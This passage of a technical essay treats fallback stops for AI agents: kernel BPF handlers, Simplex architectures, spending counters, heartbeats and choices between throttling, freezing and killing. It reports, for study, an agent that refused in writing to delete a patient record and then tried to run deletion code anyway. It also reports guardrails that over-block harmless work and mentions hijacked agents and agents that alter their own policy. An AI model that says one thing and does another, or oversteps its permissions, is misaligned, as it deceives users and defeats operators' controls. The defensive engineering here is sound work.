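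Hocko found a harder case, in which an earlier victim is still exiting when the handler runs. The handler should wait, because killing a second process would needlessly destroy that process's work. But a handler that waits kills nothing, so it cannot get the flag set. Gushchin suggested letting a handler report a limited number of times that memory would soon be freed before the kernel took over. Hocko replied that counters work badly for events that finish at unpredictable times, and that the kernel would have to track shortages at several levels at once.

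Hocko then asked whether the check was worth having, since only administrators can load handlers and the serious consequences of a bug might make authors careful. Gushchin still preferred complete safety, but he increasingly agreed that the check's limitations could cause more trouble than the check prevented, and he leaned towards dropping it.

That choice may be reasonable for a kernel, where a few experts write handlers and administrators decide which to load. It is harder to justify for agents, because people change agent policies often, sometimes with a model's help, and an agent may be able to alter its own policy. An operator therefore can't rely as much on the policy author's care, which makes an independent check more useful.

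### A handler that never returns

Both conditions at step 6 require the handler to finish, so the built-in killer in Gushchin's design has to wait for each handler to return. When the policy ran in a daemon, the killer could act whatever the daemon did, and moving the policy into the kernel gave up that major advantage.

The code in the third version sets no time limit on a handler. It relies on the verifier to reject programs that could loop forever, but a program that is certain to finish may still take a long time. Handlers can also sleep (pause while they wait for something else). A slow handler could delay the killer while the machine becomes unusable.

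A handler stuck on one control group could also delay the response to a shortage in another. A related patch, Gushchin's *mm: introduce bpf_out_of_memory() BPF kfunc*, lets a BPF program declare a shortage before the kernel would. In its default mode, the system handles only one shortage at a time, and a second declaration fails with a "busy" error. In the other mode, the second declaration waits for a lock.

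Administrators can trigger a kill manually through SysRq, a set of emergency commands built into the kernel. Hocko suggested that these manual kills should always bypass the handlers and use the built-in killer, and Gushchin agreed to make this change in the fourth version. The change would help an administrator who sees that a handler keeps making bad choices, but it may not help with a stuck handler if the manual kill has to wait for the same lock.

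Hocko and Gushchin had both raised a more general worry about the 2023 proposal, that new code running when the system is already in trouble can make the trouble worse, for instance by requesting a lot of memory. Corbet pointed out that this is true of any code run at that point, whether or not it uses BPF.

### How sched_ext returns to the default

The Linux CPU scheduler decides which process runs next on each processor. A feature called sched_ext already lets administrators load their own scheduler as a BPF program. If the custom scheduler makes a detectable error, or leaves a process that is ready to run waiting too long, the kernel removes it and restores the default.

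Unlike in Gushchin's design, the kernel directly detects that a process was ready but did not run, so it does not need a report from the custom scheduler. This check catches schedulers that hang as well as those that make bad decisions. The time limit works like a watchdog timer, which acts when an expected signal fails to arrive.

| Design | What brings in the built-in mechanism | Time limit on the policy | What happens to the failed policy |
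|---|---|---|---|
| A daemon with the kernel's killer behind it | The kernel cannot supply memory | None needed, since the killer does not wait | It keeps running if it can |
| BPF handlers, third version | No handler returns success with the flag set | None | It stays loaded and runs first next time |
| sched_ext | An error or a stalled process | Yes | The kernel removes it |

Removing a failed policy is useful, and agent designers could do the same. In Gushchin's third version, the buggy handler in the example would fail the same way at every shortage until somebody noticed. With removal, the machine would continue on the default behavior after one failure. For the invoice agent, an operator could have the harness switch to a plain limit of one call per minute and alert someone if the program that assesses progress returns no result for two minutes.

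Removing a faulty scheduler works well partly because its mistakes are usually recoverable. A process that waited too long has lost time, but the default scheduler can still run it. A faulty memory handler, however, may kill a database before anyone removes the handler. A policy that can take irreversible actions therefore needs limits on those actions in advance, as well as a way to remove the policy.

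A scheduler could also pass the test while slowing every process, as long as it never stalled one long enough to trigger removal. Running several policies on one machine is harder still. In the discussion of Gushchin's first version, the kernel developer Tejun Heo said that a rough prototype with multiple sched_ext schedulers attached ran for several seconds "before melting down".

### Where the proposal stood in May 2026

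Gushchin led a session on BPF and memory management at a kernel developers' summit in May 2026. By then, according to *Controlling memory management with BPF* (Corbet, 2026), developers had proposed BPF controls for out-of-memory handling and several other parts of memory management, but none had reached the mainline, the official version of the kernel.

Gushchin called safety and fallback the hardest obstacle. Even defining "safety" was difficult. He considered it acceptable for a faulty program that controls network traffic to drop every packet, but less acceptable for a faulty scheduler to starve half the tasks on a machine. He also asked what should happen if a faulty program left the system unable to recover any memory.

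Neither of the remedies he discussed was attractive. Time-based fallbacks were ugly and hard to implement. The kernel could instead route each action through a monitoring function, much as the kill function sets the flag, but every type of action would need its own solution, and the monitoring could slow the system down.

Safety was one reason for the delay, but Gushchin considered the most important obstacle to be the worry that the kernel would have to support any new connection points for BPF indefinitely. Starovoitov also wanted the interface to come with working policies, and in the January discussion he had insisted that the patches include a production-ready handler. Gushchin answered that he wanted to settle the interface before putting anything into production, and they agreed on a first handler modelled on systemd-oomd. At the summit, Starovoitov called sched_ext "a mistake" because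 its production schedulers had stayed outside the kernel's own code.

Although the proposal has been carefully reviewed, it has no record in service. The review exposed gaps in the handover, but there is no evidence of how often handlers would fail or how often the built-in killer would have to take over. The daemon arrangement has been used in practice, and it is probably the safer one for designers of agent controls to copy where speed is not critical.

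### What carries over to agents

The same order of control applies directly to AI agents. Ideally, the fixed stop should act on a condition it checks itself, as the kernel's killer did when a daemon ran the policy. If the stop has to wait for the policy's answer, the wait needs a time limit. The verifier cannot replace this limit, because an agent's policy is usually an ordinary program or another model, and neither is guaranteed to finish.

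Time limits may also be easier to use for agents than for a kernel, because a machine that has run out of memory can do very little while it waits. An agent overspending by a dollar an hour can usually continue for another five minutes while a separate program checks whether the policy's response has worked. But five minutes could be far too long for an agent that is sending payments.

The kernel's check on progress also works for agents, provided that the policy cannot change the evidence. Suppose the invoice agent's policy reports that it has slowed the agent to one model call a minute. All of the agent's model calls pass through a gateway that keeps its own count, which the policy can read but not change. A program outside the policy reads the count twice, five minutes apart. If the count has risen by about five, the policy has worked. If it has risen by 200, the fixed stop acts, whatever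 the policy reported. The program needs a fresh starting count for each check, just as the kernel clears its flag before each handler, because old evidence could make a new failure look like a success.

Unlike the kernel's flag, this test measures the result directly. It would also avoid Bobrowski's problem, because any method that reduced the number of calls would pass. *AgentCgroup* applies the kernel's controls to agents' processes, and an operator can take similar readings for memory and processor time from the kernel itself.

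Checking that an agent has stopped is much harder than checking that memory is free. The kernel allocates all of the machine's memory, so it can count how much is free, whereas no single component can track everything an agent is doing. The operator can confirm that a process has exited, but sub-agents and requests already sent may outlast it, and an automatic restart may start it again.

A reading of zero is also ambiguous. If the gateway counts no calls for five minutes, the agent may have stopped, may be waiting for a slow database query before resuming, or may be reaching a model by a route that bypasses the gateway. Saying that the agent has stopped is partly a prediction that it will take no further action anywhere, unlike a report of more free memory, which describes only the present.

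The operator can replace that broad question with narrower ones that have definite answers, such as whether spending on this account is still rising, whether this process still exists, or whether the bank now refuses this credential. Each answer covers only one route through which the agent could act, so the fixed stop should list the routes it has checked instead of reporting that the agent has stopped. Where no check is possible, a sensible default is the kernel's rule, which treats any success that can't be confirmed as a failure and lets the next layer act. This will cause some false trips, and whether they are acceptable depends on how much work a stop destroys.

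## Setting the point at which the fixed stop acts

A fixed stop has to act before an agent reaches the limit its operator cares about, because noticing the problem and stopping the agent both take time. Control engineers have an exact rule for how early a simple backup must take over from a complex controller. The rule depends on a model of the machine, and there is usually no such model for an agent, but the rule's method of accounting for delay also applies to budgets and counters.

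### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could safely use controllers too complex to verify. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough that engineers can prove it is safe. A decision module checks the machine at regular intervals and puts one of the two in control.

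Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but they cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list within a time limit, and a small checker tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the final list is correct whatever bugs the fast program contains.

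The decision module for a moving machine has to look ahead, because the machine cannot return to an earlier state the way the slow program can start again from the original list. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The sophisticated controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the simpler one could keep it stable.

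### The switching rule

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call a state recoverable if the baseline controller could take over there and keep the machine safe from then on. Under their rule, the advanced controller keeps control only while every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable.

In their algorithm, the decision module works out which states the machine could pass through during the next interval and which it could be in at the end. The advanced controller stays in charge if all the states along the way are safe and all the end states are recoverable. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over. A proof by induction shows that the baseline controller can still keep the machine safe at any handover. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and the module lets the advanced controller continue only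 if the machine will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. The proof assumes an accurate model of the machine and working hardware.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose baseline controller only brakes. At speed v, with maximum braking a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. If the module that triggers braking checks every 0.5 seconds, the vehicle covers another 10 m between checks, so the module has to brake at any check that finds an obstacle less than 50 m away.

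The 50 m figure assumes that the advanced controller holds its speed. If the controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check, the vehicle would cover 10.4 m, reach 21.5 m/s and then need 46.2 m to stop, so the switch would have to come at about 57 m. At constant speed, checking every 0.1 seconds would reduce the distance to 42 m.

In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) identify two timing questions for a designer to settle: whether the module checks often enough, and whether recovery finishes within a known time. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for recovery. An agent's operator needs a deadline because the agent may keep spending until it stops.

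Switching too early is also a problem, because people may turn the stop off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that automatically pulls F-16 fighters out of dives. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system would not be a nuisance if it acted with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

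### Whether the fallback must be the trusted part

In Sha's design, engineers have to prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a system can be safe without this proof. The paper's design repeats four steps.

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
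2. A backup planner, which may itself be a neural network, adds commands that should leave the machine safe. For a car, these might steer it to the roadside and stop it.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence would keep the machine safe indefinitely, the module stores it in place of the previous one.
4. The machine carries out the first command in the stored sequence.

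If the planner's proposal is unsafe or arrives too late, the module continues with the earlier sequence, which it has already checked. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers produce. In one case study, neural networks flying a group of F-16s without these checks caused a collision. With the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

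This challenges the idea that the fallback must be the trusted part, but the system still needs a trustworthy part. The theorem requires a decision module that never accepts an unsafe sequence, an accurate model of the machine, and a safe sequence to start with. For most agents, the original design is easier to follow, because an engineer can check a mechanism that refuses further calls, but nobody can reliably simulate what an agent and the systems around it will do next.

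The black-box design is more useful where stopping requires a plan, as with an agent that is moving a live database. Before each step, the agent could submit a script that would return the database to a consistent state. A checker would run the script on a copy, and the agent could take the step only if the script worked. If the agent then failed, the fixed stop would run the last script that had passed. A model could write these scripts, since nobody would have to trust them in advance. However, the copy might differ from the live database, for example if customers were still adding records.

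### Why the rule transfers badly to agents

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) call it an open question how to adapt such ideas to systems that a language model controls. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that advise industrial operators, keeps an independent checker between the model and the plant but does not claim Simplex's formal guarantees.

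The main difficulty is that nobody has a model of which states are recoverable. Physics limits how far a vehicle can travel in half a second, so the decision module can calculate where it might be at the next check. But an agent with write access to a database can empty a table in one call. Every state in which it could make that call is one step from disaster, so a strict version of the rule would never let the agent work.

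The rule also assumes that the decision module has accurate information about the current state. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) covers tools whose responses may not match what happened. A bank might carry out the invoice agent's payment and then fail to send a confirmation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a blind retry after an uncertain response can duplicate the action. If the fixed stop acts after the uncertain response instead, the operator doesn't know whether the supplier has the money.

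Halting may not be safe either. A car can usually stay parked at the roadside, but an invoice agent that halts between making a payment and recording it leaves the accounts wrong. Physical systems also have moments when intervening is unsafe. The F-16 system does not act during aerial refuelling, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend monitors that block a sudden recovery while, for example, one robot is attached to another. An operator should list the moments when halting an agent would be unsafe. If the agent can only halt safely between steps, the stop has to trip early enough for the agent to finish its current step.

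Agents are easier to analyse when they can be in only a limited number of defined states, with explicit rules for moving between them. *DART* (2026) studies recovery for agents of this kind. If the invoice agent can only be reading, matching, awaiting approval or paying, its designer can decide in advance where it may safely halt. In a research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose explicit models of the surroundings for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, with Simplex as the last layer of protection. Their proposal concerns machines rather than office software.

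Engineers also use a rougher method when they cannot write equations for every danger. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) gave their rover a "safety envelope" that can limit its speed and its distance from obstacles. An agent's operator can also set limits on anything countable. Such limits don't guarantee that every state within them is recoverable, but they bound some kinds of loss.

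### Counters

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends budgets and termination criteria to prevent endless chains of tool calls. Most of the limits an operator can fix in advance rely on four counters, each with a gap that another can partly fill.

| Counter | Possible limit for the invoice agent | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 50 per invoice | Loops, even if each call is cheap | A few very expensive steps |
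| Money | $30 a night | Costly calls and growing histories | Work that costs nothing, or charges that arrive late |
| Time | 4 hours a night | A call that never returns | Many actions in a short time |
| Child agents | 5 at once and 20 a night | Agents that keep starting others | A single agent working alone |

Yu and colleagues asked agents to calculate an average profit from a file. One agent found the right answer within a few turns but kept repeating the same calculation until the ten-turn limit stopped it. The researchers counted three identical calls in a row as a loop. A stop set at that threshold would have halted this agent sooner, but it could also halt agents that are retrying a call for a legitimate reason.

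Child agents need a limit on their total number as well as on the number each parent may start. If every agent may start five others, three generations produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents. Child agents should also spend from their parent's budget. Otherwise the invoice agent could get another $30 each time it started a child.

An operator can choose the numbers by adapting the method used for the F-16s. Experienced staff can go through records of past runs, both good and bad, and mark where they would have stepped in. A fixed stop that trips somewhat later than those points will rarely interrupt work that an attentive person would have allowed. If the loss before the stop trips would be unacceptable, the policy has to act earlier, or the agent needs less access.

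### Heartbeats

Counters other than clocks respond only when something happens, so they can't detect that a program has gone silent. A watchdog can, by waiting for a heartbeat, a signal the program sends at regular intervals, and stopping the agent if the signals cease. Hobbs and colleagues include missing heartbeats among the faults that a safety system should check for in its own components. Similarly, if a controller in Black-Box Simplex gets stuck in an infinite loop and no command arrives in time, the decision module uses a default command. The time limit in Linux's sched_ext also works this way.

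For the invoice agent, the most useful heartbeat comes from the policy. Suppose the policy sends a signal every 10 seconds to the gateway that handles model calls, and the gateway refuses further calls after 30 seconds without a signal. If the policy crashes, the agent can start new model calls for at most 30 seconds, but a single lost signal does not stop a healthy agent. The policy should send the signal from the same loop that assesses the agent, because a separate timer might keep sending after the assessment has hung.

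A heartbeat from the agent is much less informative, since an agent stuck in a loop is still running and can keep sending them. The operator can make it more informative by having the harness send one only when the agent finishes an invoice, but the time limit then needs to be longer.

The advantage of a heartbeat is that no stop command has to reach the gateway. If the network between the policy and the gateway fails, the agent loses access to its model automatically. This will sometimes be a false trip, because the policy and the agent may both be working properly. False trips are usually acceptable for an agent that can make payments, but perhaps not for one that only reads files.

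### Token buckets

A limit on the total does not control how quickly an agent can use it up. An agent with an allowance of 5,000 emails a month could send them all in the first ten minutes. A token bucket limits the speed. It holds up to b permits, called tokens (unrelated to the units of text that models process). Each action uses one permit, and new ones arrive at r per second until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the next action waits or fails.

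In any period of t seconds, the agent can take at most b + rt actions, because it can use only the b permits in a full bucket and the rt permits that arrive meanwhile. With b = 100 and r = 5 per second, the limit for one minute is 100 + 5 × 60 = 400 actions. If the bucket is empty at the end of that minute, the agent can take at most 300 actions in the next.

The operator should set b to allow the largest legitimate burst and r to allow the fastest pace the agent needs to sustain. Over a day, the same bucket would permit 432,100 actions, so the operator still needs a limit on the total. The bucket also treats a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment alike unless the operator makes larger payments use more permits.

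A token bucket's bound holds whatever the agent is trying to do, provided that every action has to pass through the bucket. Unlike a loop detector, the bucket does not need to detect a fault.

### Allowing for overrun

Yang and colleagues also describe a water tank with a pump. The controller must turn the pump off once the water level passes 9, and the level rises by another unit while the pump shuts down. A controller that waited until the level reached 10 would end up with 11. Agents overrun their limits in the same way:

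**trip point = ceiling − (maximum rate × total delay)**

Suppose twenty agents each spend $10 a minute, or $200 a minute together, and halting them all takes 45 seconds from detection. They spend another $150 in that time, so the stop must trip at $350 to keep the total within $500.

Delay before detection also lowers the trip point. If charges take 30 seconds to appear in the spending count, the agents spend another $100 before the stop can react, so the trip point falls to $250. Nesti and colleagues likewise warn that designers of Simplex systems have to measure the full end-to-end delay.

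| Agents | Total delay | Overrun | Trip point for a $500 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 seconds | $50 | $450 |
| 20 | 45 seconds | $150 | $350 |
| 20 | 75 seconds | $250 | $250 |
| 40 | 45 seconds | $300 | $200 |
| 20 | 150 seconds | $500 | None |

In the last case, the agents could spend the entire $500 before the stop took effect, so no trip point would work. An operator whose provider reports spending hourly has this problem and needs a faster count, such as one from the gateway.

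The calculation has to use the highest possible spending rate. If the twenty agents can start twenty more at the same cost, a stop that trips at $350 may let the total reach $650. Changing the model can also make the figure wrong, because a new model that spends twice as fast doubles the overrun. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, but for a spending limit this is true only of the code.

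A token bucket sets a maximum rate when the agent's own maximum is unknown. With the bucket above and a 45-second delay, the agent can take at most 100 + 5 × 45 = 325 more actions after the trip.

For model calls, the operator can avoid the overrun altogether. Before sending each call, the gateway reserves the call's maximum cost, and it refuses any call that would take the total past $500. When the call ends, the gateway releases the unused amount. This requires a known maximum price for each call, and the gateway may refuse some calls early. If twenty agents each reserve $2 at a time, refusals may start when actual spending is only about $460. The reservations also don't cover fees from outside services that arrive later.

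A limit on a rate also needs a release point. If a stop slows the agents at $200 a minute and releases them at $199, they may switch back and forth between slowed and normal operation. Phan and colleagues avoid this by returning control only when the machine is far from the switching point, or when a simulation shows that it won't have to switch again soon. An operator could require spending to stay below $100 a minute for ten minutes before releasing the agents.

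### Harms that counters miss

A single destructive command may cause serious harm while using almost none of an agent's allowance. Yu and colleagues told agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Within the ten-turn limit, one agent refused in writing, read the database file several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The experiment is weak evidence of how often current agents would do this, because it had only four tasks and newer models have since replaced the seven it tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

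The invoice agent could do similar damage in one call by changing a supplier's bank details or emailing the customer list to a stranger. An agent could also leak one confidential document a day and never exceed a normal rate. Lowering the limits wouldn't help, because a limit low enough to prevent the first harmful call would also prevent the first useful one.

The operator instead needs a check that runs before the action. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) presents ARGUS, a system that checks for a separate, byte-for-byte copy of a file before an agent changes the original. It checks for the copy itself because a backup tool may have run without producing a usable one. This applies the idea behind Simplex to a single action, allowing it only if recovery will still be possible afterwards. The invoice agent's operator could do the same for a supplier's bank details by requiring a saved copy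 of the old details and a 24-hour hold on payments to that supplier.

Restoring a backup cannot recall an email or a completed transfer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats permission and reversibility as separate guarantees, and an agent may well have permission to do something that nobody can undo. The remaining safeguards for such actions are preset limits on amounts and recipients, or human approval. A $5,000 limit on each transfer would still let the agent pay a disputed bill for $4,900, so the operator should set the limit no higher than the firm could afford to lose on one wrong payment.

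## Choosing between slowing, freezing and killing

After choosing a trip point, an operator still has to decide whether the stop should slow, freeze or kill the agent. The choice depends on how likely it is that the agent has run away, how much work a kill would destroy, and how much harm a slowed agent could still do. If someone can look at the agent soon, freezing it is often the best first response. Killing makes sense when the evidence of a runaway is strong or the possible harm is large, and slowing suits an agent that is probably healthy.

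### What each action preserves

Suppose the invoice agent runs in its own Linux control group and has finished 22 of 40 invoices when its stop trips. Each of the three kernel controls in *AgentCgroup* would leave the agent in a different state.

The soft limit, memory.high, slows the agent by putting pressure on its memory. The agent keeps its history, its place in the list and its open connections. But the limit slows only work that needs memory. A payment request needs almost none, so the agent could keep paying suppliers at nearly full speed. To slow the payments, the operator needs a limit on the payment tool itself, such as a token bucket.

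Writing to cgroup.freeze suspends the agent with its history intact, but systems outside the agent keep running. The model provider may finish a reply, and charge for it, while the agent is frozen and can't read it. If the agent had locked a supplier's record, staff cannot edit that record until the agent resumes. The agent's information also goes out of date. An employee might pay invoice 23 by hand during the freeze, so the harness should reread the invoice before the agent continues, so that the firm doesn't pay twice.

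Writing to cgroup.kill ends every process in the group, including any that start during the kill. A script that ends processes one at a time could miss a child process that the agent had just created. A kill also frees the group's memory, which a freeze alone does not do.

A kill erases whatever existed only in the processes' memory, but files and logs stored elsewhere remain. A designer can therefore greatly reduce this loss by saving the agent's history outside its sandbox after every step, as Anthropic's hosted service does. If someone has hijacked the agent, the saved history contains the planted instruction, so the operator has to restart from a point before the agent read it.

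### How healthy agents behave

*AgentCgroup* also measured how much memory and processor time coding agents use when nothing limits them. It recorded both every second while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on tasks from the benchmark SWE-rebench. The 144 runs consisted of 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The agent program used about 185 MB of memory. Tools such as test suites raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for one or two seconds before it fell back. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. A single hard limit works badly for such an agent, because a limit near the peak reserves memory that is idle most of the time, while one near the average makes the kernel kill the agent during an ordinary test.

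A controller outside the kernel may react too late. The researchers estimate that a daemon takes tens of milliseconds to react. Most bursts last longer than that, but memory grew by as much as 3 GB a second, so even a 50-millisecond delay could let an agent use another 150 MB.

The findings on repetition are more useful for building a loop detector. The researchers defined a retry group as three or more consecutive runs of the same test command by an agent. They found at least one in 28 of the 33 Haiku tasks (85%) and 108 of the 111 GLM tasks (97%). The longest group had 56 consecutive retries. Retry groups took up about 7% of execution time with Haiku and 21% with GLM.

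A breaker that tripped on the third run of the same test command, the threshold that Yu and colleagues used for loops, would therefore have stopped almost every task, including those that were going well. Some of the retries were probably wasteful, since the figures include tasks that the agents failed to solve. But programmers routinely rerun the same test after changing their code, and the result can be different each time. A better breaker would count a repeated command only when neither the code nor the test output has changed.

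### Throttling instead of killing

The researchers then built a controller that delays a group's memory requests from inside the kernel and can freeze the group if the shortage gets worse. They tested the delays by replaying three recorded memory traces, one high-priority and two low-priority, at 50 times their original speed. Together the traces needed about 1,233 MB, but the test limited them to 1,100 MB.

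The kernel killed one of the low-priority processes when the controller was off, but all three processes finished when it was on. The controller delayed low-priority requests 239 times, and the high-priority process took only 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the controller reduced the 95th-percentile latency of the high-priority process's memory requests from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

This is a small test of a prototype, with traces from one agent framework. It replayed the traces instead of running live agents, which can lose their history or try a different approach, so it doesn't measure the effect on an agent's work. It does show that delaying processes can replace killing them when a memory shortage is brief. The processes were only 133 MB short, and each burst soon ended. A process that kept requesting more memory would eventually reach the hard limit despite the delays.

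The paper argues more generally against killing agents as a fallback, for three reasons:

- Restarting is slow. Setting up the container and the agent took 31–48% of total task time.
- A kill destroys minutes of accumulated history, which the researchers say cannot be saved and moved.
- The second run may take a different path. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

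The second reason depends on the design, because an agent loses much less if its harness saves its history elsewhere. The third can be an advantage, since an agent stuck in a loop may do better on a fresh attempt.

The argument also concerns honest agents that compete for memory. Throttling an agent that is emailing customer records to a stranger only slows the leak, and preserving that agent's state has little value except as evidence.

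The operator can also kill a single command or query instead of the whole agent. The prototype puts each shell command in its own control group, so the kernel can end a test suite that uses too much memory and leave the agent running. The agent then receives a message with the command's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. The invoice agent's harness could do the same with a database query that never returns, so the agent would lose one query instead of its history from 22 invoices.

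### What false trips cost

*AgentGuard* (2026) gave a coding agent 15 learned guardrails, which are checks that block risky actions. Three reviewers assessed 300 runs on 100 tasks. In 55 of the runs (18%), the agent left harmless work unfinished because a guardrail intervened. The main remaining problem was getting the agent to continue safely with the work it could still do after a guardrail tripped.

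Fewer false trips generally mean more finished work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, and found that they tended to complete fewer safe tasks when a guardrail had a higher false-positive rate. With the guardrail AgentSpec, which had a false-positive rate of 3.4%, agents completed 63.8% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail.

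More protection can bring many more false trips, though. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gave agents safety instructions for handling third-party "skills", add-on packages that teach an agent to do a task. When the agents chose whether to load the instructions, they over-blocked 1.9% of the time on harmless skills but gained little safety. Always loading the instructions made the agents much safer but raised the over-blocking rate to 22.5%.

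The same error rate does far more damage if each trip kills the agent. Suppose a stop wrongly trips on 2% of invoices, independently of one another, in a run of 40. If it skips only the affected invoices, the agent still completes about 39 of them. If it kills the run, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, and restarting from the first invoice gives it the same chance. The trips may not be independent, though. A year-end batch that legitimately exceeds a limit will exceed it on every attempt, so automatic restarts would never finish the work.

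### When a kill is worth its cost

Suppose killing a healthy agent destroys $5 of work, and a throttled runaway still does $45 of harm before someone intervenes. Let p be the probability that the agent is a runaway. For simplicity, assume that killing an agent prevents all further harm and that throttling does not harm a healthy agent.

Killing then has an expected cost of 5(1 − p), because it wastes $5 only if the agent was healthy. Throttling has an expected cost of 45p. Killing is cheaper when 45p > 5(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 5/50, or 10%. In general:

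**break-even chance = lost work ÷ (lost work + harm under throttling)**

| Agent | Work lost in a false kill | Harm if only throttled | Kill if the chance of a runaway exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent without payment access | $5 | $45 | 10% |
| Agent near the end of a long analysis | $200 | $45 | 82% |
| Invoice agent that can pay suppliers | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% |

The consequences are usually easier to estimate than the probability. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga similarly told Cybernews, in comments about CrowdStrike's kill switch, that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop.

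A fairly accurate detector can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are runaways, and a detector flags 9 of them along with 5% of the 990 healthy runs, which is about 50. Only 9 of the 59 flagged runs are runaways, so p is about 15%, just enough to justify killing in the first row of the table. If the detector flagged 10% of the healthy runs, p would fall to about 8% and throttling would be the better choice.

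A breaker that trips after three repeated commands does much worse. If it flagged all 10 runaways and 97% of the healthy runs, as the GLM measurements suggest it might for coding agents, p would be about 1%. That is about the same as the share of runaways among all runs, so the alarm would give the operator almost no information.

Freezing changes the calculation because it allows time to find out more. Suppose a person can review a frozen agent for $1 and always reaches the right answer. Freezing then costs $1 whatever the value of p. With the original figures of $5 and $45, freezing is cheaper than throttling when p is above about 2%, and cheaper than killing when p is below 80%. At p = 15%, freezing costs $1, killing about $4.25 and throttling about $6.75.

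This advantage depends on the review being cheap and prompt. At the 10% break-even, killing and throttling each cost $4.50, so a review that costs more than that is never the cheapest option. If the only qualified reviewer is asleep, the cost also includes the delay to the remaining invoices.

These figures leave out harm the agent has already done, since none of the three actions can undo it. They also express harm in money. An operator might reasonably refuse to put a price on a leak of medical records, and instead stop the agent at any credible sign of one.

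### Redirecting the agent

Another option is to refuse a single action and let the agent look for a safer one. *OSGuard* (2026) describes how this works for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

1. The agent proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
2. A second model reads the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe.
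3. If the action is allowed, the system carries it out.
4. Otherwise nothing happens on the screen. The agent receives a short explanation and proposes a different action from the same state.

Commercial tools offer a similar choice. The agent framework Strands Agents supports a control plugin with two responses. "Deny" raises an error and ends execution, while "steer" sends the agent a correction. The documentation recommends deny for content that must never go through, such as passwords in a tool request.

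In 2026, the security company Check Point compared blocking agents' dangerous actions outright with redirecting the agents to a safe alternative. According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, redirecting prevented attacks about as well as blocking, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any security mechanism. Check Point promotes redirecting, and it tested the approach in a research setting, not in a commercial product. ETN's report gives no figures.

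Academic work gives the idea some independent support. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) trained guardrails that replace a risky action with a safe one instead of only blocking it. In simulated driving and online commerce, the guardrails reliably kept agents from crashing or going bankrupt while preserving task performance. A simulation can define a collision exactly, but an office agent's guardrail may have to determine whether an email amounts to a data leak.

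Check Point advises stopping a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, but redirecting an agent that pursues its own task too forcefully, which it considers the much more common case. The two cases may look the same when the stop has to act. An operator can avoid diagnosing the cause by basing the response on what the agent tried to do. For example, the invoice agent could get a second chance after requesting the wrong file, but not after trying to change a supplier's bank details.

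Redirecting also lets an agent try repeatedly to get past the check, with an explanation after each failure. A persistent agent might eventually find a harmful action that the second model accepts, so the operator should limit the number of refusals. Redirecting works only if the agent responds well to the explanation, so a fixed stop should not depend on it.

### A ladder with time limits

These responses work best in sequence, each with a limited time to solve the problem. *AgentCgroup* uses a short sequence of this kind, throttling first and then freezing. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for human approval and a circuit breaker for repeated patterns, and recommends layering them.

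Many firms seem to rely on a single response. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. According to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, 11% said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% only log it, which leaves the agent free to continue.

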